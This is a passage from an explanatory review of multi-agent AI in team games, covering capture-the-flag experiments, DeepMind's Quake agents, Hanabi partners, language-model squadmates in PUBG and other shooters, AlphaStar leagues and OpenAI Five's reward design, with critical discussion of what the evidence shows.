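| View 2 | 1 | 0 |
| View 3 | 0 | 0 |

After the procedure found View 1, the attacker could still score every time by heading straight for the flag. View 2 stopped that but let the evasive attacker through. If the defence uses View 1 with probability $p$ and View 2 otherwise, the evasive attacker scores with probability $1-p$ and the direct attacker with probability $p$. The defence does best by using each view half the time, which limits expected captures to 0.5. The procedure then found View 3 and another view that stopped both attackers, which reduced expected captures to 0, compared with 1 when using the whole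 map.

The defender's rule makes it stand still when it sees no attacker. Views 1 and 3 hid the attacker at the right moment, which exploited this quirk and made the defender wait in a better position.

Frost and colleagues also tried a map of 200 points based on real streets, with two players a side and defenders that patrolled near the flags. For one set of starting positions, expected captures fell from 2, the maximum, to 0. Across ten random sets, the average fell from 1.40 to 0.65, and for some sets the procedure found no improvement. Random views did slightly worse than full visibility, averaging 1.49 captures.

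The views also seem to fit the known attackers too closely. Each new attacking rule added to the game on the 200-point map immediately became the attackers' most frequent choice. Frost and colleagues did not test their views against rules outside the set of three, and both sides' rules stayed fixed during play. A learning attacker might find weaknesses that none of the three rules exposed.

### Learned teams on real boats

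Maritime Capture the Flag is a rare case where researchers can observe a team outside its simulator. *Pyquaticus* (Crowley, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for robotic boats on a field 160 metres long. A boat takes the flag by coming within ten metres of it. On its own side, a boat can tag an opponent at the same distance, and the tagged boat must return to its base before rejoining play.

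Crowley and colleagues trained a two-boat team to imitate people in 50 simulated games against a scripted team. The trained team then won 99 of 100 simulated games against the same opponent. One boat lured both opposing boats forward and tagged them, while the other went around to take the flag. The boats copied this clear division of work from people, and it depended on the scripted team attacking aggressively.

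On the Charles River in Massachusetts, the trained team won one game, tied one and lost one. It made 17 tags to the scripted team's three, so part of the tactic carried over from the simulator. But each team captured five flags across the three games. The current sometimes pushed the trained boats out of bounds, which counted as being tagged. In the simulator, invisible walls had kept boats on the field. Three games are too few to measure the drop in performance precisely.

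Teams trained by reinforcement learning did poorly in a 2023 competition with real boats at sea. Beason, Novitzky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, give these averages per game:

| Type of team | Games | Flags taken | Captures | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scripts with fixed roles | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
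| More advanced rules | 15 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained in Pyquaticus | 20 | under 1 | under 1 | 3 |

Under the most successful rules, both boats attacked until an opponent entered their half, then returned to tag it before attacking again. The learned teams mostly stayed near their own flag or along the edges of the field. Beason and colleagues think this happened because the teams so rarely captured a flag in training that they had little chance to learn from the reward.

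Pyquaticus's default rewards show how defensive play can develop. A boat gets 50 points for taking the flag and 100 for bringing it home, and loses 100 if an opponent tags it. Suppose a raid succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise ends in a tag before the boat reaches the flag. Its average value is

$$150q - 100(1-q),$$

which is negative unless $q$ is above 40%. A beginner succeeds much less often, so it learns to stay at home. The competitors adjusted these rewards, but the same problem can arise with other values. DeepMind's Quake agents, by contrast, put a large weight on picking up the flag early in training.

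The competition was an imperfect test of learning against hand-written rules. A change of location caused configuration problems for the learned teams, and strong winds pushed some of their boats out of bounds. The designers of the most successful rules also improved them during the first few days of the event.

*The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* (Dasgupta, Novitzky and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition with three boats a side, held mostly in simulation. The top eight entries ranged from deep reinforcement learning to hand-designed planning and search. A key difference between teams was how they handled collisions, and the results showed a trade-off between winning and safety.

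## Matches with and against people

DeepMind's Quake agents trained only with each other, so playing beside people was a demanding test of how well they could work with unfamiliar teammates. Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience playing first-person games and ran five tournaments of eight players each.

### The tournament

Each person first played two matches against Quake's scripted bots, then seven more in randomly mixed teams. Their teammates and opponents could be other participants, FTW agents or versions of the agent without the slow network. The maps were indoor mazes that neither the people nor the agents had seen before. Nobody told the players who was an agent, and the rules banned talking.

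Two agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than two humans, or about one extra flag every 19 seconds. Wan (2019) reports Elo ratings of 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong humans (the top fifth of participants) and 1050 for average humans. If a team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings, two agents would be expected to beat two strong humans about 97% of the time.

They also imply that an agent paired with an average human would be slight favourites, at 57%, against two strong humans. But this assumes that an agent contributes as much beside a person as beside another agent, and a test of ad hoc play should measure whether it does.

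There is less direct evidence on mixed teams. No pair of humans beat a pair of agents, but a human with an agent for a teammate did so 5% of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It might equally mean that one agent occasionally beats two without much help. Pairing an agent with a player who stands still would show how much the human added. The sample was also small. The 40 people filled 280 places in these matches, so there were at most 280 matches, divided among many combinations of players.

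DeepMind reports that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the humans, but its account gives neither the questions nor the scores. The humans were strangers who could not speak to each other, so they had no easy way to agree on who would defend. Participants may also have rated a partner as collaborative just because it captured many flags.

Hiding the agents' identity probably made the ratings fairer, since beliefs about a partner can evidently affect how a team plays. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled a supposed AI teammate. Teams with this "AI" still did worse overall than openly human teams, although the difference was not significant on easy tasks. Some Quake players may still have identified the agents by their unusually fast reactions.

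The agents did not face an organised human team in the tournament. The human participants had two five-minute matches to get used to this version of the game, whereas each agent had played about 450,000.

### Reaction time and accuracy

An obvious objection is that the agents won because they were quicker and more accurate. Jaderberg and colleagues measured large differences in both.

| | Agents | Humans |
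|---|---|---|
| Average time from an opponent appearing to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time from an opponent appearing to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Valid attempts that succeeded | 80% | 48% |
| Tags made from more than five map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

Timing started when an opponent entered the player's 90-degree view and stopped when the player tried to tag an opponent within a 10-degree cone at the centre of the view. The measured times therefore include turning and any deliberate wait for a better shot, as well as reaction time.

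Humans had some advantages over the agents too. They saw a sharper picture that updated more often, and they could aim more finely, which may explain why they made far more long-range tags. Strong humans were not significantly faster than average ones, so speed doesn't seem to explain why some people played better than others.

To test how much accuracy mattered, the researchers randomly cancelled some of the agents' tags in matches against scripted bots. At 80% accuracy the agents won essentially every match, and at 40%, which is below the human level, they still won 90%. At human-like accuracy they won more often than humans did against the same bots.

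However, their average winning margin in flags was then comparable to the humans' margin. The tournament's headline result was a margin of 16 flags, and accuracy may account for a good part of it, even if it accounts for much less of the agents' win rate. But the researchers did not retrain the agents, which kept playing as though their tags would succeed. With practice, the agents might have recovered some of the lost margin.

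Cancelling tags also lengthened the agents' average time to a successful tag. Their win rate did not change at averages of up to 375 milliseconds, but fell to 85% at 448 milliseconds. Humans averaged 627 milliseconds, so the agents still had a speed advantage in this test.

In a later, better test, DeepMind trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, or four steps at their rate of fifteen per second. If this delay added to the original agents' reaction time of 258 milliseconds, the total would be 525, close to the human figure of 559. The new agents could adapt to the delay throughout training, perhaps by learning to anticipate where opponents would be.

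Strong humans won 21% of their matches against the delayed agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The agents and the humans made similar numbers of tags, but the agents captured, picked up and recovered more flags. This suggests that quick reactions do not fully explain the agents' advantage.

These results don't establish that the agents won through better teamwork. The tag counts don't show whether a player tagged a flag carrier at a critical moment or an opponent who posed no threat. No test gave the agents both human-like accuracy and a human-like delay throughout training. Besides reflexes and strategy, navigation could also explain the wins, since an agent that has practised in hundreds of thousands of mazes may get to the flag sooner.

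Pairs of humans could play the fetch test, which has no opponents to tag, to help separate these explanations. If the humans fetched far fewer flags than the agents did, navigation and the timing of runs would explain much of the gap.

Bots in other games have this problem too. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) still lists reaction time as a key feature that separates bots from people, and notes that bots often receive game information directly, without having to perceive it. DeepMind's agents, by contrast, had to work from the screen.

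### Two testers who could talk

People had little chance in the tournament to learn their opponents' habits. In a separate study, Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a pair of FTW agents. The testers could talk freely and play the same pair repeatedly.

The two human players began on a single complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours of practice, they were winning consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' favourite routes, then worked out how to capture flags by a different route. Carrying out the plan required precise communication between them.

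The researchers then changed the map for every match, as in training, and the testers could no longer find a reliable strategy. The testers won 25% of the matches and drew 6.3%, so the agents won about 69%. Those percentages would fit as few as 16 matches, with four wins for the testers and one draw. If there were only 16, the testers' true chance of winning could plausibly have been from about 10% to 50%.

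The paper's main text states that the testers won only 25% of matches "even after twelve hours of practice", and leaves out their success on the fixed map. The supplement describes both tests and gives the six-hour figure. Neither explains the difference in hours. Twelve hours was most likely the total, with six spent on the fixed map and the rest on changing ones. News reports such as the one in Dawn repeated the twelve-hour version and also left out the testers' earlier success.

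The fixed-map result shows a limit on how the agents adapted. An agent could remember where it had been during a match and change its route, but it learned nothing from one match to the next because training had ended. The testers could reuse what they had discovered in earlier matches, while the agents kept taking the routes that had just lost them the game. Most of the testers' discoveries became useless when the map changed.

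The role of communication is less clear. The testers could talk in both conditions, so talking was not enough to beat the agents on unfamiliar maps. It may have been necessary on the fixed map, where two people had to time their moves around the agents' routes. To test this, researchers would need a second pair of testers with the same practice but no voice link. Comparing the testers with the silent tournament players would not answer the question, because the testers were professionals and had far more time.

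A group that DeepMind labels "exploitability testers", possibly the same people as before, won 30% of matches against the agents with the built-in delay. This is only slightly more than the testers' 25% against ordinary agents on changing maps, and the samples may be so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that slowing the agents down solved the testers' main problem.

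Go offers a more dramatic example of a strong program with a weakness that people can exploit. FAR AI's *Human games* records an expert, Kellin Pelrine, beating a leading Go bot in 14 of 15 games by repeating one known attack. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage. Anyone who did not know the attack would have found the bot a formidable opponent. Similarly, the Quake agents' high average win rate is weak evidence of how they would fare against opponents who had studied them.

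This matters for applying the result to Counter-Strike, where teams play fixed maps and study recordings of their opponents. Professionals facing a team of agents that could not change its habits between matches would have the same conditions in which the Quake testers won.

DeepMind's later agents for the full game of Quake III did play on fixed tournament maps, including Future Crossings, where they played a mode called Harvester, and Ironwood, where they played one-flag Capture the Flag. DeepMind's brief account gives no win rates for the agents' test matches against its researchers. It also does not describe a second exploitation study, which would have been particularly useful because players can memorize fixed maps.

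### Learned partners in Hanabi

The Quake participants' good opinion of their artificial teammates contrasts with results from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can share information only through a limited number of hints. They try to build stacks of cards for a score of up to 25.

In an early experiment, 29 people scored about the same with Other-Play, a learned partner, as with SmartBot, which followed hand-written rules, but they clearly preferred SmartBot. Three of them reached 24 points with Other-Play and still strongly preferred SmartBot. Experienced players were especially negative about Other-Play, and some participants gave up on teamwork after it failed to act on their hints.

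*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 241 people and eight kinds of bot. Each person played four games with one bot and four with another, without knowing which they were, then rated the teamwork. Other-Play again did poorly, but agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people don't reject partners simply because they are learned. Off-belief learning discourages agents from relying on private conventions, so a hint means what it appears to mean.

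The score of a human-AI team only weakly predicted how people rated its teamwork. Excluding a bot that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings in a simple linear model. The data also undermine a common test of ad hoc play, which pairs a program with unfamiliar programs. Scores in those pairings had no significant correlation with people's ratings. Other-Play had the best average score when paired with a range of other programs, yet people rated it poorly.

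Visible mistakes seemed to matter more than their frequency would suggest. Siu and colleagues gave players a button for flagging a partner's questionable moves. When players pressed it after the bot played a card, 43% of the time the bot should have known the card was unplayable. An agent can lose a person's trust through a few such moves, even when its overall results are good.

The Quake agents probably fared better partly because the two games differ. In Hanabi, nearly every move is also a message, and both players see every mistake. A Quake teammate is usually out of sight, so a person may never notice that an agent took a strange route or ignored a chance to help, but will notice that it came back with the flag. The good ratings in Quake therefore don't show that the agents would be good partners in a task where people have to understand each move.

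The results may also depend on who took part. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes anonymous Hanabi games in which agents had random usernames and waited before moving, so that people could not easily identify them. The agents tended to work better with non-experts, while experts did clearly better with other experts. Although the groups were small and the margins of error were large, professional Quake players with a regular partner might have judged DeepMind's agents more harshly than the tournament's participants did.

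An informed and practised mixed team might have done better than the Quake tournament suggests, because participants did not know which teammates were agents and had little opportunity to work out how best to use one. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people worked with an AI on a simulated surveillance mission. Those who had read about the AI beforehand, or practised with it, formed sophisticated team strategies sooner than those who had not. However, reading about it also made people more cautious, which kept them from reaching high scores.

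*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) reports ratings of several learned teammates for fluency, trust, satisfaction and balance of work. The paper's method generally compared well with other learned agents, but in teams of three, people still rated their human teammate highly.

### Later tests in shooters

Few experiments since DeepMind's have put people and agents on the same team in a shooter. MLMove's evaluators watched recordings of it playing, so they could not judge what it would be like to depend on it in a match.

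*F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI companion that takes spoken orders in *Arena Breakout: Infinite*, a tactical shooter. Twenty-four regular players compared it with randomly matched human teammates, a companion controlled through a menu of fixed commands, and playing alone. They found the spoken-command companion and the human teammates the most enjoyable and the most helpful for winning. They preferred the spoken-command companion for interaction, accurate execution of commands and efficient collaboration.

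These results are encouraging for the companion but are weak evidence of whether it improves a team's play. Wei and colleagues chose people who already had experience with it and asked for their preferences, without reporting match results. Carrying out commands is also an odd basis for comparing it with human strangers, who have no obligation to obey. By contrast, the agents in DeepMind's tournament received no orders and had to decide for themselves how to help.

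Agents can also influence human teamwork as opponents. *Gaming against AI could make you more confident with real teammates* (Pal, 2026) describes research on AI opponents in the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. Playing against them raised players' confidence and increased playing time by 50%, and more people teamed up with friends. These findings are about people's willingness to play together, not how well an agent coordinates with a person.

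A larger test of an AI teammate took place in the same game in June 2026. *You Can Play PUBG Duos with the NVIDIA ACE-Powered PUBG Ally* (Carcasole, 2026) reports that players could team up with the AI for two weeks. A public trial that large could supply the match results that the Arena Breakout study lacks, particularly if the developer compared how players did with the AI and with human strangers of similar skill.

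## Language-model squadmates in commercial shooters

A player can tell a companion built on a language model to watch the stairs, so the team doesn't need a learned message code. Several game companies have built such companions for shooters. Usually, a language model turns speech and a description of the game into a plan, and conventional game code moves the character, aims and shoots.

The conventional layer is usually a *behaviour tree*, a set of branching rules that the game checks many times a second. In a simple example from *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the character shoots at an enemy if one is in view and otherwise moves towards a known enemy location. A "selector" tries such branches in order until one succeeds, and a "sequence" carries out several steps in a row.

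Language models are too slow to aim. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that play action shooters, found that scores in cooperative tasks collapsed when the game did not wait for the model. In a two-layer design, a behavior tree can keep the character fighting while the language model works. But the model can only combine actions that the tree offers, so a squadmate cannot follow a spoken order to lift a teammate onto a ledge unless someone has built that action.

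### One spoken order from microphone to action

Suppose a player of *Arena Breakout: Infinite* says, "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot." The order divides the work: the companion guards and the player collects. F.A.C.U.L., the companion that Wei and colleagues built at Tencent, handles it in five steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A small language model called BERT-FID splits the text into two parts and labels who should do what, and where. It has to recognise that the second part is the player's own job.
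3. If BERT-FID has low confidence in its answer, a larger model takes over. It writes a short program from ready-made actions such as moving, attacking and opening a door.
4. A search looks for the red door among the labelled objects in the scene, using pictures of them if the labels are not enough. It ranks the candidates by how well they match and by their distance and direction from the player.
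5. The behaviour tree walks the companion to the door, and a synthetic voice replies.

A misunderstanding can arise at any of the first four steps, and the player may not be able to tell which one failed. The speech recogniser may mishear a word, BERT-FID may send the companion after the loot, or the search may pick a red door in another building.

The third step works only if BERT-FID has low confidence in the orders it cannot handle. Wei and colleagues therefore included unsupported orders in its training and added a term to the loss proportional to

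$$\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to intention $j$. The term is lowest when all the probabilities are equal, so the model learns not to favour any intention for these orders.

In a test with 2,550 orders from players, an ordinary BERT model passed 229 to the larger model, and together they interpreted 83.1% of the orders correctly. BERT-FID passed on 402, which raised the accuracy to 88.6%. The larger model alone reached 90.8% and was slightly quicker, taking 392 milliseconds per order compared with 470 for the pair. The pair is cheaper to run, since it could process 813 orders a second on the test hardware and the larger model only 245.

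The complete system, including the search for objects, was right 87.2% of the time and took about 613 milliseconds. That time appears to cover only the models that interpret the order and find the object, so speaking and speech recognition would add to it. A delay of this length hardly matters for guarding a door, but it makes a warning such as "behind you" almost useless. Test sessions averaged about 25 orders, so a player could expect about three mistakes per session.

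Accuracy here means that the companion did what the player meant by the order, so going to the wrong door counts as a success if the player sent it there. The measure also leaves out help that the player did not think to ask for, the only kind DeepMind's Quake agents could give.

### A controlled test of the two layers

Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, from the game company Electronic Arts and KTH in Stockholm, tested the planning layer without speech in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026). They built a two-against-two shooter in which a team wins by holding a zone for a total of eight seconds. About twice a second, a language model received a text summary of the whole game and gave each teammate one of four jobs: go to the zone, fight, hold the zone, or retreat for health. A separate policy for each job, trained by reinforcement learning, then chose movements and shots 12.5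 times a second.

They compared this team with a hand-written behaviour tree and with agents that had learned the whole game as a single policy. Each pair of teams played 1,000 matches.

| Match-up | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree against language model | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |
| Behaviour tree against single policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Language model against single policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |

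The first result is compatible with anything from a lead of about one percentage point for the language model to a lead of about eleven points for the tree, although Hösch and colleagues describe it as statistically equivalent because the difference was not significant.

The single-policy agents made about two kills for every death but still lost most of their matches. Hösch and colleagues take this as a sign of how much coordination mattered. But each of these agents had only its own observations, while the language model and the tree had information about the whole game, which could explain part of the gap.

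The comparison between the language model and the tree doesn't isolate the effect of planning either, because the tree used hand-written controls and landed 96% of its shots, compared with 32% for the language model's team. A fairer test of the planner would let the tree's rules choose among the same four learned policies.

The researchers also had 15 people play against all three teams. Nine chose the language-model team as the most human-like, and it received the highest average rating for coordination. It won 25.6% of its 90 matches against people, while the tree won 13.3% and the single policy 1.1%. People may have found the tree's fixed priorities easier to exploit, much as the professional testers exploited the Quake agents' favourite routes. However, the comparison between the language-model team and the tree rests on only 23 wins and 12 wins, all against the same 15 people.

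### Behaviour trees written by a language model

A language model can also do its planning before the match starts. In PORTAL, which Xu and colleagues developed at Tencent, the model writes the behaviour tree. The game then runs the tree without the model, so players don't have to wait for the model to respond.

PORTAL improves its trees through repeated trials. The language model writes several trees, and the program tests them in the game and keeps those that score best. The program then turns statistics such as kills, deaths and completed objectives into sentences for the language model. It also plots each match on an overhead map, and a second model, which can interpret video, comments on the tactics and rates five qualities, including team coordination. The language model uses this feedback to rewrite the weak parts of the tree.

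Much of the system is still hand-built. Programmers supply the conditions and actions that the language model assembles into a tree. Many are ordinary rules, and others are very small neural networks, each trained for one simple goal such as reaching a target. In these experiments, the language model did not train on the results, so all the improvement came from revising the trees.

Xu and colleagues ran PORTAL on player-made shooters on Tencent's platform *Yuan Meng Star*. In two runs aimed at improving the time between kills, the trees approached the best possible score. That score measures how efficiently the agents fight, and a team can improve it without coordinating any better.

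For a case study on team attack, Xu and colleagues revised the trees to emphasise coordination. They report better positioning, covering fire and division into roles. They describe these improvements as "qualitative" and give no counts of the behaviours and no win rates for the case study.

Elsewhere in the paper, the video model's ratings rise for all five qualities, including team coordination. But its comments guided the revisions, so its ratings are not an independent check. Researchers could instead run the first and last trees against the same opponents and count how often one agent fires while a teammate crosses open ground.

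Xu and colleagues also propose writing one plan for a whole team, such as two agents flanking while a third covers them, then splitting it into a separate tree for each agent. The agents would share a plan without exchanging messages during play, as in the bombsite game. They report no results for this method, and a team that always followed the same plan would be predictable.

### PUBG Ally

Krafton, the South Korean company behind *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, made PUBG Ally, the AI teammate in the June 2026 public beta. *Battlegrounds* is a battle royale, in which dozens of players fight on one map until one player or team remains. The beta's Ally Duo mode paired each player with a companion called Ella and used a third-person camera, which shows more of the player's surroundings than a first-person camera does.

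In an interview that NVIDIA (2026) published, Krafton's developers say that a behaviour tree handles Ella's movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat. A language model with two billion parameters interprets what the player wants, coordinates with the player and produces Ella's speech. The model responds to game events as well as the player's voice, so Ella can speak and act without an order.

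The model queries the game engine through tools that return short descriptions of Ella's health and ammunition, the teammate, nearby items and the fighting. The developers trained it to repeat these queries each time, because an earlier answer may be out of date. Because Ally can look up the game state this way, it is weaker evidence than the Quake agents about learning to cope with partial observability.

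Krafton trained the language model to imitate a larger one, which had a written description of the map, the items and Ella's abilities. The company also rented internet cafés, where more than 1,000 people played about 40,000 matches with development versions of Ella, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. These matches gave Krafton recordings of people talking to and cooperating with a companion, which the professional Counter-Strike logs lack.

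Fixed rules settle some questions that human teammates would have to discuss. According to PUBG's *Patch Notes* (2026), Ella always lands where the player does and leaves the match if the player dies. Players had to hold down a key to speak and release it to send the message, so Ella could not begin carrying out an order until the player had finished giving it.

Krafton found that models on remote servers often responded too slowly, so it ran Ally on the player's own graphics card. There, the model competes with the game for memory and processing time. The patch notes advise players to lower their graphics settings if Ella's answers feel delayed. The developers' interview gives no response time in milliseconds.

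Krafton's AI chief, Lee Kang-wook, said the hardest technical problem was keeping Ella's speech and actions consistent. For example, Ella might promise covering fire, and the behaviour tree might then send her to pick up ammunition. A player who ran into the open because of the promise would have been safer with a silent companion.

Ally also carries information from one match to the next by saving notes about the player and past matches, while the model itself stays the same. One player asked Ella to look for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and reported that she searched for it unprompted in later matches. The Quake agents could not carry information between matches this way.

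Krafton first compared versions using its own score for teammate quality, based on measurements of dialogue and actions. Testers ranked the versions quite differently from the score, so the company adjusted the weights to fit what players valued. That makes sense for a product, but the adjusted score may favor a pleasant companion over one that helps the team win. According to Inven Global's *AI for Games* (2026), Lee said at a July event that the main concern in deploying such agents was whether they made the game more fun and immersive.

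The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports nearly 39,000 sessions with PUBG Ally and a result of +25.1 points on a measure of whether players would recommend it. Like the good ratings that people gave the Quake agents, this result does not measure how much the companion contributed to the team. Win rates from the beta would not help much either, because players faced other human-AI pairs (TechRadar, 2026) and a better companion would have strengthened both sides.

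Krafton's Hyunseung Kim spoke about lessons from live play at the AI and Games Conference in London on 10 November 2026. The talk's abstract, *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026), lists training, evaluation with real players and deployment as topics but contains no results.

### Ubisoft's Teammates and Qualcomm's MindSand

In November 2025, Ubisoft presented Teammates, a prototype shooter whose squadmates respond to the player's voice. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports a closed playtest with a few hundred players but no controlled study, so we can't tell whether the squadmates made players more effective or just more entertained. Ubisoft has also explained much less clearly than Krafton which decisions a language model makes and which are scripted.

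The chipmaker Qualcomm has added a similar system, MindSand, to the cooperative shooter *Starship Troopers: Extermination*. *Brains on the Battlefield* (AI and Games Conference, 2026), the summary of a Qualcomm talk on 11 November, describes a language model that turns a spoken order into a plan for the whole squad, including dialogue and actions. The game's existing systems still handle movement and other basic mechanics.

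If each squadmate interprets the order separately, they may all choose the same position. A single plan for the whole squad could prevent this, but one misunderstanding would then affect every squadmate. The summary mentions squad coordination and positioning as uses of MindSand but gives no measurements of either.

### What the PUBG field study measured

Krafton began adding AI opponents to some PUBG matches in 2020, long before Ally. These opponents raised playing time by about 50%. They played slightly worse than an average person, and nothing in the game identified them as AI. After they arrived, people also played in teams about 28% more, according to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026). The researchers credit the confidence that players gained from easier wins.

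The 28% figure measures how often people played in teams, so it isn't evidence of how well the AI worked as a team. Opponents that never helped each other might have affected players' confidence as much or more.

A studio could measure an AI companion's teamwork by running a controlled experiment and comparing game logs. Krafton could randomly give some players the full Ally and others a version with the same behaviour tree but no language model. If the first group revived teammates sooner, fought the same enemy together more often and survived longer against similar opponents, the difference would show what the language model added. A third group could play with the full Ally but with their microphones off, to separate the value of spoken orders from that of Ella's own planning.

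## Which lessons hold in other team settings

The shooter research suggests four claims about teams in general: varied training partners make agents robust, wins are too rare to be the only training signal, agents can learn to coordinate without central training, and competition produces increasingly complex strategies. Experiments in other games support some of these claims better than others.

### Varied opponents

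AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, developed the idea of a training population further than the Quake work did. It played one-on-one matches, so it tests the value of varied opponents but not of varied teammates.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the forgetting that self-play can cause to rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that mostly plays rock switches to paper, then scissors, and eventually back to rock without improving. Training against a mixture of all earlier versions was not enough to prevent this in StarCraft, so DeepMind added agents to expose weaknesses.

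Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a "league" with three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** try to beat everyone. They play against themselves and against past players, and they meet the past players that beat them most often more frequently. If two past players win 60% and 10% of their games against a main agent, it meets the first six times as often as the second.
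- **Main exploiters** play only against the current main agents and look for flaws in them.
- **League exploiters** play against all past players and look for flaws that the whole league shares.

The league trained three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters for 44 days, and saved almost 900 versions of them. The final main agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

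In smaller tests on one map, a league of main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The 284-point gain corresponds to an 84% chance of beating the version with main agents alone.

Pure self-play reached almost the same rating as the usual mix of self-play and past players (1,519 compared with 1,540), but it forgot more about how to beat its past versions. Its win rate against its hardest past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that included past players. Most of the benefit of including past players therefore doesn't show up in the ratings.

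These tests isolate the value of varied opponents better than the Quake ablations do, but much of AlphaStar's variety came from human games. Every agent began by imitating them, and training penalised it for moving too far from human play. Without human data, the rating in the same tests was 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone.

AlphaStar also played its ranked games under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how well it would hold up against opponents who could play it repeatedly and exploit its weaknesses, as the professional testers did to beat the Quake agents. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiter agents explicit goals and reports that they became much better at finding weaknesses.

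OpenAI Five shows that an agent can become robust without a population. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system learned Dota 2, a strategy game for two teams of five. Each of its five characters, called heroes, ran a copy of the same policy. The system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. Training also randomly varied the heroes' starting strength and equipment.

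In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games over four days, although people abandoned about 3,100 of the games it won. Training against past versions of itself and in randomised games evidently gave it enough variety to beat most opponents. But its teammates in training were always copies of itself, so this record is weak evidence of how it would play with unfamiliar teammates.

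### Varied teammates

Evidence about teammates comes from research on *zero-shot coordination*, in which agents must cooperate with unfamiliar partners without further training, a problem closely related to ad hoc team play. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested it in the card game Hanabi.

The ScaPT method trains a main agent with a population of partners. The partners share one network except for a small decision module each, so adding a partner takes little extra memory. Training rewards the partners for scoring well but penalises them when several favour the same action in the same situation. The main agent therefore has to cooperate with partners that behave differently from one another.

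The table shows average scores out of 25 in two-player games. In the first column, agents play with partners from separate training runs of the same method. In the second, they play with 40 agents from other researchers' self-play methods. MEP and ScaPT both used populations of five.

| Training method | Same method, different run | 40 unfamiliar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Other-Play | 14.9 | 13.5 |
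| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 3.8 |
| MEP | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| ScaPT | 20.8 | 16.0 |

When paired with unfamiliar agents, both population methods did about twice as well as self-play. ScaPT's lead over MEP is far smaller than the error range of about three points, so the result is evidence for training with a population but not for ScaPT in particular.

When Hui and colleagues removed the penalty for similar actions, the partners soon behaved almost identically. Training scores stayed high, but scores with new partners fell. This is good evidence that the variety of partners matters, not just their number. DeepMind's experiments could not separate the effects of the two.

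Training with more partners also helped, up to a point. In five-player games, ScaPT's score with unfamiliar agents rose from 6.2 with a population of two to about 11.4 with five or eight, then fell to 9.1 with fifteen. The two rival methods also scored lower with fifteen than with eight. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that populations larger than eight help further.

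Hui and colleagues conclude from off-belief learning's 3.8 points that it lacks real zero-shot ability. Yet people gave agents trained this way some of the highest ratings in Siu and colleagues' study. The 40 test partners came from self-play, which encourages the private conventions that off-belief learning avoids. Whether an agent is robust therefore depends on which strangers it is paired with. Training with varied programs prepares an agent for people only if some of those programs behave enough like people.

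### Whether winning is too rare a signal

A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for each hero, so OpenAI Five received rewards for many smaller events as well as for winning. A win was worth 5 points, destroying an enemy barracks 6, and each unit of gold 0.006, while a hero's death lost it 1 point. The program also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that one side's gain was the other's loss.

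To stop the richer late game from dominating training, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

$$0.6^{T/10},$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes played. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks was worth $6 \times 0.6^3 \approx 1.3$ points, well below the 5 for a win.

The designers also had to decide how much heroes should share. They used a weight $\tau$, which they called *team spirit*. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ by its own actions and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

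$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing. When $\tau$ is 0, that hero keeps the whole point. When $\tau$ is 0.3, it receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. When $\tau$ is 1, all five receive 0.2. The total is always 1 point, but as $\tau$ rises, each hero's reward reflects its own actions less clearly.

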